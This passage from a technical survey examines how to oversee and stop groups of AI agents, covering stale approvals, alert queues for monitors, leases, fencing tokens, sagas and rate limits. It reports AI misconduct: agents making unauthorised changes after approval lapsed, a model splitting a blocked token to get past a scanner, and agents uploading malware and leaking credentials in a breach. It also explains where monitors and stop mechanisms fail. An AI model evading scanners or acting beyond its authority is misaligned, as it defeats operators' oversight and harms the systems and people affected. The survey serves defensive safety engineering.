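A gate can also fail if it checks separately that an approval is in force and that an approval covers the current version. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a customer ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and the manager issues approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. The gate finds that approval 3 is still in force and that approval 4 covers the current version, so it allows the action even though neither approval meets both conditions.

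When approvals and resources belong to different services, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The resource's service uses up the permit in the same step as the write. The software that selects a valid approval added less than a millisecond, on average, to operations that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

Version checks also block legitimate work, which is the larger problem. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents that reread the current policy before acting still made one forbidden change. Adding a version gate prevented it, but the gate accepted only 83 of the 120 actions that the policy called for. Santos-Grueiro found that agents sometimes sent two approved writes to the same ticket in one message. The first write raised the version and cancelled the approval for the second. Giving each fact its own version number reduces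 such refusals, but the designer then has to know which facts each approval depends on.

#### What language-model agents do when an approval lapses

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this gap in language-model agents. They reviewed 66 office, banking and travel tasks by hand and found that 56 contained a check that could go out of date before the agent used its result. These are tasks where an error was possible, whether or not one occurred.

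They then tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number from 55 to 53. A program that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found 14% of the vulnerable cases in the agent's own plans. The third defence combined two calls into one tool, which removed the model's reasoning step between them and shortened the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in one set of tasks. A change at a random moment is then about 24 times less likely to fall in the gap, but the gap remains unless the service itself blocks changes.

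With all three defences, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these percentages are of the 66 tasks, the difference is about three tasks.

Santos-Grueiro measured what agents do after an approval has lapsed. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each run below, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change.

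| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests.

The first column partly reflects the design, since the agents could not have discovered some changes. But their ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and the four models with complete data still made 8 to 13 of those writes. The status tool helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but most of the other models rarely used it. Notices worked much better, except when an agent had already sent its write. It therefore seems wise both to notify agents of changes and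 to have the service refuse outdated approvals.

Success rates can hide changes that agents make after losing authority. In three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the official scorer gave such changes full credit because it checks only the final database.

Since every run in the table contained a change, the experiment can't show how often approvals lapse in ordinary use, but security reports confirm that the problem occurs. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did, and in 5 it had stayed in force after a change such as a rewritten script. There is still little research on the timing problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists only two papers on it, Lilienthal and Hong's and one that found the same weakness in ten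 open-source browser agents.

#### While a person decides

Human approval makes the gap much longer. If a resource changes at random once every ten minutes on average, an approval that takes five minutes has a 61% chance of still matching the current version, and one that takes an hour has about a 1 in 400 chance. A version check prevents stale approvals from being used, but on a busy resource it wastes nearly all the reviewer's work.

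Peng compared ways to protect a pending approval. While one transfer waited for a decision, 16 unrelated transfers and one competing for the same budget came in.

| Method | Unrelated transfers before the decision | Competitor | Pending approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | 0 of 16 | Has to wait | Stays valid |
| Check again after the decision | 16 of 16 | Takes the budget | Becomes invalid |
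| Hold the affected budget | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then fails | Stays valid |
| Reserve the amount | 16 of 16 | Fails at once | Stays valid |

Reservations suit anything countable, such as money or stock. But if the reviewer is slow and eventually says no, the reserved money went unused the whole time, like the allowances in the previous section.

The result of one automatic check can also expire before another check finishes. In He and Yu's example of switching to a backup database, a measurement of the backup's lag stays valid for five seconds. If the gate runs its checks in order, it gets this measurement after 2.4 seconds, but the slowest check finishes at 8.4 seconds, one second after the measurement expires. Starting the lag check later solves this. In He and Yu's simulation, scheduling checks this way cut the number of proposals with expired evidence from 440 to 12.

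### How many alerts fifty reviewers can handle

When an automatic monitor raises an alert, somebody usually has to decide whether it is real. Suppose 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic reported on one platform, take 20 actions an hour each:

- The group takes 600,000 actions an hour.
- If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 600 false alarms an hour.
- At five minutes each, these take 50 hours of work per hour, so 50 reviewers are fully occupied.

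These rates are assumptions, but they show how quickly a small error rate adds up. Keeping 50 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 210 people working 40 hours a week each. That staffing leaves no time for real problems. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches every one, the team gets six more alerts an hour and the backlog grows by 144 a day. Reviewers would also see a hundred false alarms for every real one, which would tempt them to dismiss alerts without much thought. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where many of the thousands of daily alerts are false.

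Long waits begin before reviewers reach full load, because alerts don't arrive evenly. Queueing theory gives the average wait for a group of reviewers who share one queue:

average wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is how many alerts each can handle per hour, λ is how many arrive per hour, and P is the chance that an alert finds every reviewer busy. The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at random and that review times vary around their average in a standard way (an exponential distribution). With 50 reviewers who handle 12 alerts an hour each, it gives these results:

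| Alerts per hour | Load | Average wait | Time to clear a backlog of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 90% | 22 seconds | 1 hour |
| 570 | 95% | 1.3 minutes | 2 hours |
| 588 | 98% | 4 minutes | 5 hours |
| 594 | 99% | 9 minutes | 10 hours |
| 599 | 99.8% | 59 minutes | 60 hours |

The last column explains the others. After a burst of alerts, reviewers can reduce the backlog only with their spare capacity, which is 60 alerts an hour in the first row and one in the last. As spare capacity approaches zero, the average wait grows without limit. At exactly 600 alerts an hour, the queue never settles at a stable length, because reviewers who run out of alerts lose time they can't make up during the next burst.

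A large shared team keeps waits short until it is almost fully loaded. At 90% load, an alert would wait 22 seconds on average with a team of fifty, compared with 45 minutes with a single reviewer. These averages assume that alerts arrive independently, which is often not true of agents' alerts. If one broken service makes 3,000 agents raise an alert at the same moment, the team at 90% load needs 50 hours to clear them.

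When reviewers are overloaded, agents that need approval before acting have to wait. They produce no new alerts while they wait, so the queue can't grow beyond the number of agents, but their work stalls. If review happens after the action instead, agents keep working and the queue can grow without limit, so reviewers learn of harm later and later.

### What sampling and ranking miss

Reviewing a random tenth of the alerts cuts the load from 50 reviewers to 5. If an agent triggers n alerts for the same bad habit, a reviewer who samples a fraction p of them sees at least one with probability

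1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the chance of detection is 10% for a single event and about 90% for 22 repetitions. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers may log only one data packet in a thousand. At that rate, a behaviour must occur about 2,300 times for a 90% chance of detection. Sampling is therefore good for finding frequently repeated behaviour but unreliable for catching a single disastrous action.

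Randomly sampling individual actions also breaks up sequences. If an agent reads a customer file in one action and uploads it in another, a 10% sample includes both only 1% of the time. Sampling whole sessions at the same rate includes both actions 10% of the time.

Ranking alerts by risk keeps the most urgent ones from waiting long. Suppose the monitor marks 60 alerts an hour as high-risk and reviewers always take these first. A high-risk alert then waits about seven seconds on average for one of the fifty reviewers to become free, even if the other alerts exceed the team's capacity. The backlog builds up among the low-risk alerts, and some may never be reviewed, which is a form of starvation.

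Ranking fails when each step of a harmful plan looks harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to use an authentication token to reach other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the token. The model then split it into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never saw the complete token.

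### Ray's model of supervised teams

An organisation with several teams of agents also has to decide how good each team's supervisor should be. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) studies this decision using the economics of incentives. A system designer chooses how many agents to employ and how to reward them, but can't observe their individual effort. Effort e costs an agent ½ce², so doubling the effort quadruples the cost, and a lower c means a more efficient agent. The basic model assumes all agents are identical.

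Ray first assumes a mechanical monitor and then replaces it with a supervising agent. The harder the supervisor works, the more accurately it measures the team's performance. Supervising takes effort too, so the designer must also reward the supervisor.

Ray finds that the designer should respond to changing conditions, such as more uncertain results, by changing the team's size and leaving the rewards the same. When supervisors and workers differ in quality, pairing the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient. For example, suppose a team's value is the quality of its supervisor times the quality of its workers, and each can be 1 or 3. Matching like with like gives two teams a total value of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, compared with 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 for mixed teams.

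This may apply only partly to monitoring for safety. Ray measures success as the value of the work minus its cost, but a designer who mainly fears rare, serious harm may prefer to assign the best supervisors to the least reliable agents. Language models also don't choose how hard to work in return for payment, although Ray compares his agents to systems trained by rewards.

The model also leaves out timing. Supervisors differ in how accurately they measure performance but not in how soon, so one who detects every mistake a day late would count as excellent. Better workers may also act faster, so the best supervisor could end up with the longest queue.

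### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind do

After incidents like the split token, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions in a session. When the monitor flags a possible attempt by the model to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This spreads the reviewing over many users, each of whom knows what their own session is for. But users who want their results may quickly choose to continue.

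OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small number of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company says the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no rates. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop. The command timed out before it ran, and OpenAI might have judged it more severe if it had worked.

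In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced wider monitoring of its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If on-call teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

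Pausing agents when in doubt is a sound rule for an overloaded team, because a late review then delays work rather than leaving a dangerous agent running. Even a half-hour delay can still be too long. On 11 July, the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35, and by 05:04 they had posted the company's credentials on their message board.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for. Earlier alerts also failed to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

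Replacing human reviewers with models would shorten the review queue, if the models were reliable enough. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, an outside reviewer of the incident, who found that AI analysis of the agents' records was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This is a good reason not to let a model alone decide that an alert is false. Fortune takes it as a reason to doubt chain-of-thought monitoring, which goes a little far, because noticing that something looks suspicious is easier than explaining a complicated attack.

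OpenAI also uses a gate in its coding product, Codex. In "auto-review" mode, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face incident, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

Shah and Flynn of Google DeepMind describe a prototype that reviews coding agents' work after the fact and passes suspicious cases to people. In the million tasks it has analysed, most of the flagged events came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it, with no hostile intent. The company has used the results to build a live monitor that watches another agent, Gemini Spark, for problems such as accidental data deletion.

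Google DeepMind measures its monitoring by *coverage* (the share of activity it monitors), *recall* (the share of misbehaviour it catches) and time to response. All three have to be good. If a system covers 90% of activity, catches 80% of the misbehaviour there and responds in time to half of what it catches, it stops 36% of all misbehaviour. A designer would also want to know the false-alarm rate, which largely determines how many reviewers the system needs.

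## Stopping many agents and undoing what they did

Once a monitor finds serious misbehaviour, somebody has to stop the agents. A stop order is a message, so it takes time to arrive, and the agents keep acting until it does. An adversarial scheduler would deliver it as late as possible.

### What can outrun a stop order

The program that runs an agent can obey a stop order by not starting the agent's next step, but that may not be enough. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose a layer of software that would manage agents much as an operating system manages programs. They point out that an agent may have outstanding tool calls or delegated tokens, which are credentials that let one party act for another. Several things can therefore continue after the agent itself has stopped:

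- *Calls in progress.* Stopping an agent doesn't recall a request it has already sent. A database migration that began a second earlier may run to the end.
- *Queued calls.* If an agent has left three e-mails in a mail server's queue, the server will send them anyway.
- *Delegated credentials.* Another program may hold an access token that the agent passed on, and can keep using it.
- *New sub-agents.* An agent may start another agent after the operator has listed the ones to stop.

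The last case resembles the failed canary release. Suppose the operator lists 1,000 agents at 14:00:00, and one of them starts a sub-agent a second later. By 14:00:05 all 1,000 have stopped, but the sub-agent keeps running. Listing the agents again may not help, because the sub-agent may have started others by then.

A safer design makes every start pass through a gate, which enters the new agent in a register in the same indivisible step. The operator closes the gate and then reads the register. Every agent that started earlier is in the register and no agent can start later, so the register is complete however the agents are scheduled. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, also want sub-agents to start only through channels that the platform controls. They note that nobody can map the relationships between agents and sub-agents in advance, because the models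 create them at run time.

### How many actions happen before the stop

A simple formula limits the number of actions that can take effect between the first sign of trouble and the stop:

actions ≤ N × r × (D + R)

Here N is the number of agents, and r is the most actions each can take per minute. D is the time it takes to detect the problem and order a stop, and R is the time from the order until no further action can take effect. With 1,000 agents and 4 actions a minute, the formula gives these limits:

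| Detection (D) | Revocation (R) | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 40,000 |
| 8 minutes | 1 minute | 36,000 |
| 8 minutes | none | 32,000 |
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 24,000 |

Halving the revocation time prevents only a tenth of the actions, because most of the delay comes from detection. Even instant revocation would leave 32,000 actions. Many of these may be harmless, but someone may have to check them all.

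The formula gives an upper limit only if its inputs are upper limits. If four actions a minute is an average, a burst can exceed it unless a gate enforces the rate. N has to include sub-agents. If the number of agents doubled every five minutes, they would take about 87,000 actions in ten minutes. R has to cover whichever way of acting takes longest to stop. If one service accepts an access token for an hour without checking whether anyone has revoked it, R for that service can be an hour, however fast everything else stops. Calls already waiting in outside queues have to be added to the total.

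### Leases

An operator can't count on reaching every agent to stop it, and one that doesn't respond may be slow rather than stopped. The operator can instead let each agent act only while it holds a *lease*, a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed leases as a way to keep copies of files up to date. A server that grants a lease on a file lets no one change the file during the lease without the holder's approval. If the server can't reach the holder, it waits until the lease runs out and then allows the change. With a ten-second lease, a crashed computer can delay a change by ten seconds at most.

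A group of agents could use leases as follows:

1. A lease service gives each agent permission to act for two minutes.
2. The program around the agent renews the lease before it runs out.
3. To stop the agents, the operator tells the service to refuse all renewals.
4. Each agent loses its permission within two minutes, even if no message can reach it.

Ordinary code has to renew leases, because a model can't renew a two-minute lease during a five-minute inference. A renewed lease therefore shows only that the program is running, not that the agent is behaving well.

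The holder must regard its lease as shorter than the server does, or it may go on acting after the server thinks the lease has ended. Gray and Cheriton give the holder this term, or zero if the result is negative:

holder's term = server's term − time for the lease to arrive − allowance for clock error

If a ten-second lease takes one second to arrive and the clocks may differ by half a second, the holder can use it for 8.5 seconds.

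Shorter leases stop agents sooner but need more renewals. Gray and Cheriton found ten seconds a good choice for their file system, where it cut by 90% the traffic needed to keep copies consistent, compared with checking on every read. A thousand agents with ten-second leases need at least 100 renewals a second, compared with about 8 for two-minute leases. In the example above, ten-second leases would prevent about 7,300 of the 40,000 actions.

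Delegation can make stopping take longer. Suppose an agent renews its sub-agents' leases, and they renew the leases of their own sub-agents. When the operator refuses to renew the first agent's lease, that agent can still run for up to two minutes. Just before its lease ends, it can renew a sub-agent's lease for another two minutes, and the sub-agent can do the same one level down. The three levels can then take up to six minutes to stop. If no lease may outlast the lease of the agent that granted it, all three levels stop within two minutes. Sharma and Shah require that revocation reach every tool an agent can call, but they don't specify how it should pass down a chain of agents.

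### The agent that resumes too late

A lease alone doesn't prevent an agent from acting after the lease expires. Kleppmann (2016) describes this problem for ordinary programs that share a file. It can make the stock count wrong in the same way as when an operator replaced a slow agent. Agent A reads 10 under a lease, its program freezes, and the lease expires. Agent B gets the lease, reads 10 and writes 9. A's program then resumes as if its lease were still valid and also writes 9.

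As with approvals, a last check just before the write isn't enough, because the program may freeze between the check and the write. Kleppmann mentions programs that stopped for several minutes during garbage collection. Even if the program never pauses, the network can delay the write, as in an incident at GitHub where it held up messages for about 90 seconds.

The remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that the lease service raises every time it grants the lease. Suppose A receives 33 and B receives 34. Each sends its number with every write, and the database stores the highest number it has received. B's write raises that number to 34, so the database rejects A's late write, which carries 33. The project behind etcd, a data store that can grant leases, publishes two small programs that reproduce both the error and this fix.

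#### What leases and tokens assume

Leases alone are safe only in a synchronous system, where message delays, pauses and clock errors have known limits, and those limits must be small compared with the length of the lease. Kleppmann shows how a wrong clock can let two clients hold the same lock in Redlock, a method in which a client holds a lock if a majority of five servers grant it. Client 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so the lock expires there too early. Client 2 gets the lock from C, D and E, and both clients now have a majority. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann acknowledged some good points in it but did not change his conclusions.

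With fencing tokens, a wrong clock can end a lease early and waste an agent's work, but the database still rejects writes from a holder whose number is too low. For this protection to work, the lease service must never repeat or lower a number, even after a crash. Kleppmann thinks a service running on several servers would probably need a consensus protocol for this. The resource must compare the number and carry out the write in one indivisible step, and must keep the highest number it has seen when it restarts. A mail server that doesn't check the numbers will still send A's late e-mail.

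Reads need tokens too. Suppose B holds token 34 and has read the count but hasn't written yet. If only writes carry tokens, the database has not received token 34, so it accepts A's late write of 9. B then also writes 9, and one sale is lost despite the tokens. Kleppmann recommends including a token with every access.

Stopping a whole group is harder because no agent B takes over. If nobody presents token 34, A can keep writing with 33, so the operator has to send a higher number to every resource as part of the stop. The time these messages take also counts towards R.

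### Sagas

After a stop, some of the 40,000 actions may need undoing. Locking shared data until a job ends would make that easier but would keep other agents waiting. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a compromise for long transactions, such as processing an insurance claim.

A *saga* divides the work into steps T1 to Tn, each of which commits separately. Each step has a compensation, C1, C2 and so on, that reverses its effect. The last step may not need one. The system guarantees that one of these two sequences will run:

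- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1

In the first, all the steps succeed. In the second, the saga stops after step j and the compensations run in reverse order.

A compensation must reverse its own saga's change rather than restore the old data. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations. A saga books a seat, which makes 41, and another customer then books, which makes 42. If the saga fails, its compensation must subtract one and leave 41. Writing back the old value of 40 would erase the other customer's booking.

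The instructions for undoing a step must also survive a crash, so Garcia-Molina and Salem have the system store each compensation by the time its step commits. Agents need the same precaution, because an agent that has stopped can't provide the steps to reverse its last action. CoAgent's tools already do this by preparing an inverse before they act.

Some sagas contain a point of no return, which arc42's *Saga Pattern* calls the *pivot*. If a step after the pivot fails, the system retries that step until it succeeds instead of undoing the earlier ones. In a shop, the pivot might be charging the customer's card. If shipping then fails, the system keeps trying to ship the goods.

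#### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. In its main example, a model plans a trip and the user approves the plan. Agents then book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. A graph of dependencies between steps determines what to cancel, and the model then replans only the affected part.

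SagaLLM keeps its record of past actions outside the model's context. This is useful because a model that loses track of past actions can't reliably choose which ones to undo. In one of Chang and Geng's planning problems, a driver was due at an airport at 12:40, and a traffic alert arrived at 13:00. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had the driver set out for the airport at 13:05, as if the first trip had never happened.

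The experiments provide little evidence about undoing real work. Chang and Geng tested their system on four planning problems in March 2025 and report individual schedules but no success rates. The system made no real bookings, so the experiments did not test whether it could cancel one. They also describe compensation as restoring the original state, but they compensate for a flight by cancelling it and paying the fees, which leaves the traveller with less money.

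Steinder and Franke object more broadly that sagas depend on a designer preparing the compensations in advance, which isn't possible when a model chooses the steps as it goes. SagaLLM avoids this problem in its travel example by fixing the itinerary before the first booking, but an agent repairing a live cluster can't settle its steps beforehand. A compensation for each tool would help, though the right way to undo one call may depend on what the agent did next.

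### Where compensation fails

Steinder and Franke classify actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and would require special authorisation for irreversible ones. An action can change class while an operator is still deciding whether to undo it.

A payment is usually compensable at best, because a refund is a second payment. The fees for the first may be lost, and a recipient who got the money by mistake may already have spent it. An unread message may be reversible if the mail system can recall it. Once someone has read it, the sender can only send a correction, and the reader may act on the message before the correction arrives.

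An action is harder to undo once other agents have acted on its result. Suppose agent A wrongly raises a price from 20 to 25, and agent B then sends 300 invoices. Restoring the price doesn't correct the invoices. Compensation can also do damage itself. If A creates a database and B stores customer records in it, running A's prepared inverse, which deletes the database, destroys B's records.

SagaLLM's graph could reveal this conflict if it included B's step. But sagas let other work, including other sagas, use their results before they finish, so the graph may not include B's step. The logs may also not show which earlier results B relied on. Even with a complete record, cancelling the mistaken reservation would free the seat but wouldn't bring back a customer who found it taken and booked with another airline.

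A compensation can also arrive too early. If a booking request is stuck in the network, the cancellation may reach the hotel first, when there is nothing to cancel. The booking request then arrives and goes through. To prevent this, the system can wait to send the cancellation until it has confirmed the outcome of the booking request, or the hotel's software can store the cancelled booking number and refuse any later request that uses it.

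### An orderly shutdown

Sharma and Shah list several clean-up tasks for ending an agent: cancelling tool calls, revoking tokens, closing sessions and saving a final audit record. They don't include refusing new work, which should come first. A safer order would be:

1. *Refuse new work.* Stop accepting tasks, starting sub-agents and renewing leases.
2. *Revoke credentials.* Cancel access tokens and send every resource a higher fencing token.
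3. *Settle the calls in flight.* Cancel each call or let it finish, and record whether it took effect, didn't, or might have.
4. *Take a final record.* Save the logs, the state of the shared resources and a list of what still needs repair.

The order prevents several races. If the operator revoked credentials first, a sub-agent that started a moment later could receive new ones. If the operator cancelled calls before revoking credentials, an agent might treat the cancellation as an ordinary error and retry the call. A record taken before the calls settle would miss their results. Once no agent can act and every call has settled, the agents' logs stop changing, so the operator can collect them in any order.

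The third step needs a time limit, because one unresponsive service could otherwise hold up the shutdown forever. When the limit passes, the operator marks the call as unresolved and looks into it later, for example by asking the payment provider whether it refunded an order. For calls that nobody can cancel, Sharma and Shah propose that the system record a compensating action or a limited repair plan.

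Cancelling a task partway can be riskier than finishing it, since a half-completed database migration may be worse than either the old database or the new one. But an agent under suspicion shouldn't keep its access just to finish the job or clean up. A separate recovery program with its own narrow credentials can do that after the agents have lost theirs.

Neither proposal for an agent operating system reports a shutdown test. Sharma and Shah present a design without an implementation, and none of the four benchmark scenarios they suggest measures how quickly agents stop. Steinder and Franke describe rossoctl, a prototype built on Kubernetes that includes identity checks and a gateway for tool calls, but they report no experiment in stopping a group of agents. They judge that sagas for agents exist only in partial form and still need new theory. To measure R, an operator would have to stop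 a group of agents on purpose and count the actions that still take effect.

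## Where real schedules and shared resources break the assumptions

A guarantee against an adversarial scheduler covers schedules that may never occur, so a designer who requires that guarantee may build a slower and more complicated system than necessary. Real schedules also have patterns that neither adversarial nor random models describe well. Agents that look separate often depend on the same provider, model or software.

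### When the schedule is random

Many programs that share memory are *lock-free*, meaning that some operation always finishes, whatever the schedule, but one process may lose every race and never finish its own. A *wait-free* program guarantees that every operation finishes, but is hard to design and not always efficient. Programmers mostly use lock-free programs and rarely see a process starve. Alistarh, Censor-Hillel and Shavit (2013) offer an explanation in *Are Lock-Free Concurrent Algorithms Practically Wait-Free?*.

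A *stochastic scheduler* replaces the adversarial one and picks one process to act at each step. Its choice may depend on the whole state of the system, but every process that hasn't crashed must have at least some fixed probability θ of being picked. An adversarial scheduler is the case θ = 0.

If some operation always finishes within any T steps, whatever the schedule, then a process that gets T steps in a row must finish its own operation, because no other process has acted. When each process has at least a θ chance of being scheduled at every step, the chance that a given process gets the next T steps is at least θ^T. Every process therefore finishes with probability 1, and Alistarh and colleagues put the expected wait at no more than (1/θ)^T steps. With θ = 1/10 and T = 6, that bound is a million steps, so the result guarantees completion but not a useful speed.

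For a better bound, they assume that all n processes are equally likely to act at each step. They study programs that work like optimistic validation. A process prepares for q steps, reads the shared state in s steps, and then tries to install its change in one indivisible step. This succeeds only if no other process has changed the state since. Otherwise the process reads again and retries.

| Steps taken by the whole group | Worst schedule | Uniform random schedule |
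|---|---|---|
| Until some process finishes | Grows like q + sn | Grows like q + s√n |
| Until a given process finishes | No limit | Grows like n(q + s√n) |

The stock count shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 100 programs keep trying to subtract one, and a failed attempt returns the current count. Just after a success, only the program that succeeded has the current count. Each later step picks a program at random. If that program has the current count, it succeeds. Otherwise it fails and receives the count for its next attempt. The next success comes when some program has been picked twice, counting the winner's success as its first pick. This is the birthday problem with 100 days in the year, and it takes about 12 attempts on average. With four times as many programs, each success would take only about twice as many attempts.

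Random schedules also weaken the impossibility result for consensus. Alistarh and colleagues cite Aspnes, who designed a fast deterministic consensus algorithm for a schedule with random noise.

They say their hardware measurements fit the assumption of a uniform scheduler reasonably well over long runs, but they don't claim that real schedulers are uniform. They also give an example of an algorithm that starves processes even under a random scheduler. After each failure, a process waits before retrying, and the wait grows with the number of successes so far. With ten processes, the first to succeed keeps winning forever in all but about one run in 11,000. Agents could develop a similar problem if each failed attempt adds text to their context and slows the next one.

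### When timing depends on the task

An agent's speed depends on what it is reasoning about, so agents that share a file don't have equal chances.

Suppose other agents change a file at random, once a minute on average. An agent with an easy edit needs ten seconds and passes validation about 85% of the time. An agent with a hard edit needs five minutes and passes about 0.7% of the time, so it would need roughly 150 attempts, or more than twelve hours. It keeps failing because its task is hard, even though no other agent is working against it. A lock would let the hard edit through, but every other agent would have to wait.

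A group's decisions can also be biased when agents' response times depend on what they find. Suppose seven agents review a software release, and the coordinator acts on the first four replies. Agents that find no fault reply in twenty seconds, while agents that find one spend three minutes describing it. If three agents find a serious fault and four find nothing, the four favorable replies always arrive first, and the coordinator approves the release without reading any objections.

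A voting protocol that is safe under every schedule would still prevent two different verdicts here, but its verdict would tend to favour the opinions that arrive quickly. Results that assume a scheduler whose decisions don't depend on message content, such as the one Geffner and Halpern define, may not apply at all, because a message's delay now reveals something about its content. Holding all replies until a fixed time removes the bias if every reply arrives by then.

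The software that runs the models also reacts to what agents do. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, describe a scheduler that can take an agent off the graphics processors while it waits for a tool. When capacity becomes free, the scheduler ranks the waiting agents:

1. It prefers agents whose earlier text is still in a processor's memory. This credit halves every ten seconds, so after a minute only 1/64 of it remains.
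2. Among equals, it prefers agents whose tool has returned or should return within a second.
3. Among those still equal, it prefers agents with longer contexts.

The scheduler therefore treats an agent that runs a long test suite differently from one that reads a short file. The first result of Alistarh and colleagues allows for such differences as long as θ stays above zero. But a strict ranking can leave an agent with no chance of running while higher-ranked agents fill the processors, unless another rule limits the wait.

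Agents can slow each other down without sharing any data. In one test by Li and colleagues, agents worked on separate programming tasks on the same eight processors. When the number of agents running at once rose from 16 to 64, latency rose by 64% under their scheduler and more than tripled under another, ThunderAgent.

A time limit that suits 16 agents may be too short for 64. If a coordinator treats slow agents as dead and starts replacements, the replacements add to the load and slow the other agents further, which leads the coordinator to start even more. Waits that grow over time, which Dwork and colleagues used to handle unknown delays, are safer here than any fixed limit.

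### Rate limits and synchronised retries

Providers of hosted models limit how many requests and how much text a customer can send per minute. Agents that use the same access key share this limit, even if they work in separate repositories.

On 15 April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started eleven Claude Code agents that shared one API key (*HIVEMIND*, 2026). Three failed after a dropped connection or a server error, each having used about 45,000 tokens. The other eight did not fail because they happened to send their requests at different times. The researchers say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, which is plausible, but they don't report trying it.

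Agents that each retry rejected requests on their own can keep colliding. Suppose a provider accepts five requests at a time and rejects the rest, and 100 agents send requests at the same moment. Each rejected agent waits one second, then two, then four, doubling each time. Because they all follow the same rule, they retry together, and only five get through in each round. The last five would succeed in the twentieth round, six days after the first, even if the provider could have served everyone in twenty seconds, though real programs would give up long before then. This is a livelock, and adding random differences between the waits breaks it up.

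HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It limits the number of simultaneous requests, tracks the remaining quota, and retries failed requests itself after a partly random delay. It halves the limit after an error or a run of slow responses and raises it gradually while responses are fast. If at least half of the last twenty requests have failed, it rejects all requests for ten seconds and then sends one trial request.

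Agyemang and colleagues tested it with scripted agents and a simulated provider. The table shows the percentage of agents that died.

| Scenario | Agents | Without HiveMind | With HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate limit only | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Rate limit only | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Rate limit only | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Replay of the April run, with random errors | 11 | 73 | 18 |
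| Strict limit and frequent errors | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Sudden slow responses | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Much of the difference comes from having retries at all, because the scripted agents failed at the first error they couldn't recover from. In the April scenario, 64% of agents failed without HiveMind's retries, and 82% failed with only the limit on simultaneous requests. The tests don't include agents that retry on their own, the alternative that Agyemang and colleagues argue against.

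The results also vary between runs. The full system lost two of eleven agents in the main test of the April scenario and none when the researchers reran it to compare components. On two real model servers running locally, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind, because these servers queue requests instead of rejecting them. The experiments provide good evidence that a shared limit can kill agents that have nothing else in common, but little evidence of how often this happens to agents with ordinary retry software.

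Abnormal, a company whose agents investigate suspicious e-mails, reports that its live system completed about 77,800 investigations a day from 29 September to 28 October 2026. The company found that inference limits its throughput and that adding workers can't overcome a provider's rate limit. If model requests share capacity with other work, agents waiting for inference can also delay tools and finished results, so Abnormal gives model requests their own capacity limit.

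It also avoids repeating work when the same e-mail reaches several people. Over sixty days, it reused a completed result about 1.04 million times instead of starting a duplicate investigation. The company reported this figure itself and doesn't say how often agents failed or hit a rate limit.

#### Outages that stop the monitors too

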